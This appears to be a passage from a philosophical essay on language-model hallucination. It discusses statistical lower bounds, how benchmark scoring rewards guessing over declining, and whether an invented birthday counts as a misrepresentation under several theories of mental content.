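N is the number of training examples, and s is the singleton rate, the fraction of those examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. The bound holds with probability at least 99 per cent. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20 per cent of them give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else, and δ is zero. The two middle terms are then about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least about 18 per cent when the bound holds.

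The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data can be used to estimate how many others don't appear at all, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds on a walk belong to species that the walker saw only once, the next bird has about a one in five chance of being a new species. Similarly, many birthdays that appear only once suggest that people will ask about many others that don't appear in the data. The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

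Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their result therefore makes hallucination inevitable only for systems that closely fit their training text. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, likewise separates the claim that a well-calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does.

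The theorem is about outputs, and an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), shows that the errors it covers can occur without false states. The paper describes a simple program that memorises every fact in its training text. When the program generates text, it either repeats one of those facts or makes up a new claim at random, at rates chosen to match the training text. Every fact in its memory is true, but it still hallucinates about as often as the theorem requires. The paper uses this program to show that the lower bound on hallucination cannot be raised much.

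Later training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing a person's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, therefore scores better on average than declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the average score for guessing a birthday falls from about 0.003 to about −8.97.

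### One invented birthday

Suppose a piano teacher, Mara Velling, was born on 12 October and no training text mentions her birthday. A user asks the model for it, and the model answers "3 July". On Dretske's strict definition, information is always true, so no state has false content.

On an etiological theory, the standard for the states is what training favoured, which for a model with only pre-training is fitting the text. Suppose that in the training text, sentences that begin "This person's birthday is" always continue with a date, and that birthdays are evenly spread over 365 days. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has an average loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and no model that lacks the fact can do better on average. A model that instead gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over the dates would have a loss of about 11.8 bits, so the honest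 answer is worse by the standard of text prediction.

A text predictor can therefore meet its own standard while producing a false sentence, because the standard applies to its probabilities, which may be as good as the evidence allows. The false date comes from a random draw made after the network has computed them. Before the draw, no state favoured 3 July over any other day, so the sentence did not express a false state about Mara Velling. The draw can create one afterwards. If the user asks for her star sign, the model will probably say "Cancer", and the state behind that answer may represent her as born in early July. In that case the hallucination caused the misrepresentation. A defender of the model could say that this state means only that the conversation gives her birthday as 3 July, which is true.

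Real models sometimes favour one guess over others. The model might strongly favour 3 July as Mara Velling's birthday because it confuses her with a footballer of a similar name. If texts about her would give the true date, a state that puts her birthday on 3 July is wrong even as a prediction of text. States like this are the strongest case for calling a hallucination a misrepresentation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can add a standard that concerns the world if it rewards true answers. A definite wrong date is then false by that standard as well. The effect on the recognition state, which controls whether the model answers, depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, training favours a state that allows any answer with some chance of being right, rather than one that occurs only when the model has learned the answer. The state's occurrence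 in the Mara Velling case is then not an error. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, training favours a state that occurs only when the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right, and its occurrence in that case is an error. On an etiological view, the choice of scoring, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a matter of fair marking, therefore also affects what the state means, as long as developers train models by the same scheme or keep the ones that score best.

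If a state's function comes from the model's deployment, whether a hallucinated output involves misrepresentation depends on how the model is currently used. In a library's chatbot, the recognition state is useful because it lets through answers that the model knows, so it is wrong when it lets through a guess. If a novelist uses the same model to invent birthdays for minor characters, no state has failed.

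| View | Evenly spread guess | Definite wrong date | Recognition state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict information | Nothing false | Nothing false | Nothing false |
| Selection history, text prediction only | Right about the text | Wrong, unless texts give the same wrong date | No refusal for it to control |
| Selection history, true answers rewarded, guesses free | No date to be wrong about | Wrong | Right |
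| Selection history, true answers rewarded, wrong answers penalised | No date to be wrong about | Wrong | Wrong |
| Deployment for answering factual questions | No date to be wrong about | Wrong | Wrong |
| Deployment for inventing characters | No error | No error | No error |

The sentence "Mara Velling was born on 3 July" is false in every row, though in the last row the model may not be asserting it. The third column assumes that the recognition state gets its content from how later layers use it. If the state instead means only that the name is familiar, it is wrong in this case whenever the name is unfamiliar, regardless of the scoring.

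### No propositions, no concern for truth, or just mistakes

Some philosophers think these questions about false states are misplaced, because a language model has nothing inside it that could be true or false. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth belongs to whole propositions, such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. On this view, models hallucinate because truth and falsity can't constrain what they generate. Mácha concedes that false training text causes some hallucinations, but he is mainly interested in claims that the text doesn't contain. As a remedy, he proposes building simple propositions into the model's most basic vectors.

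If this is right, no state should separate true statements from equally plausible false ones, and no change to a state should make answers more truthful. The probe results count against the first prediction, though not decisively, since a probe may pick up plausibility or familiarity instead of truth. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites evidence against the second, a 2023 finding that shifting a model's states along directions correlated with truth can make its answers more factual. Mácha could reply that one signal for "true" isn't a proposition, because it doesn't specify what is true. That reply seems fair, but making it means accepting that something correlated with truth can affect the output.

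Built-in propositions wouldn't be enough to stop the guess about Mara Velling's birthday either. A database of true propositions has no entry for it, and avoids a false answer only if it also declines to answer when an entry is missing. Mácha recognises a related problem, which he calls the truth source problem. Even a model able to represent true propositions would need someone to supply them. Since that supply is limited, the model also needs a way to detect what it lacks. The recognition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something like this, though imperfectly.

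Others describe hallucinated outputs as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. Hicks and colleagues (2024), among other philosophers, apply the term to ChatGPT. Mácha sees a resemblance because training aims at plausible text. But he thinks a model differs from a bullshitter, who understands the standard of truth and could choose to meet it, because a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

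If indifference to truth is a claim about a model's states, it predicts that the model will answer the same way whether or not it has the relevant fact. The models that almost never refused questions about invented athletes come close to this, since their states distinguished the names but their answers didn't reflect it. Gemma-4-12B doesn't fit the prediction, and neither does Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to name a paper by Batson. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that on questions about the arts and research, models were more likely to decline when the subject was invented than when it was real but obscure. Plain indifference describes these models poorly, because they respond to signs of their own ignorance. It better describes a model that has only been pre-trained, since its loss depends on the text and not on whether the text is true.

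Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all the usual mental terms, including "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting", even as metaphors. They hold that a metaphor fails if the two things compared are too unlike, if it is unclear which of their features correspond, or if the thing used for comparison is itself unclear. The inconsistent use of "confabulation" gives their complaint some support. Mácha uses it for invented claims that don't occur in the training text, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for errors that recur whatever the phrasing. A made-up birthday that changes with every attempt may count as confabulation in the first sense but not the second.

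Pantsar and Fabry prefer to speak of factual mistakes. They doubt that faulty hardware or programming bugs typically cause these mistakes. They think it more likely that pre-training and fine-tuning failed to pick up the patterns needed for accurate answers, meaning those that developers think will satisfy users. This explanation is compatible with all the evidence because it doesn't predict whether a false state lies behind any particular mistake. An engineer therefore can't use it to decide whether to correct a stored date, make the output follow a state that doesn't currently affect it, or teach the model to decline.

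Their warning is most useful when the model guesses. A person who hallucinates experiences something definite, such as a voice saying a particular thing, so the word "hallucination" can lead us to look for something similar in the model. "Misrepresentation" isn't a mental term in the same way, since maps and fuel gauges misrepresent too. But it can also mislead if we take it to mean that the model had a date for Mara Velling before it gave one.
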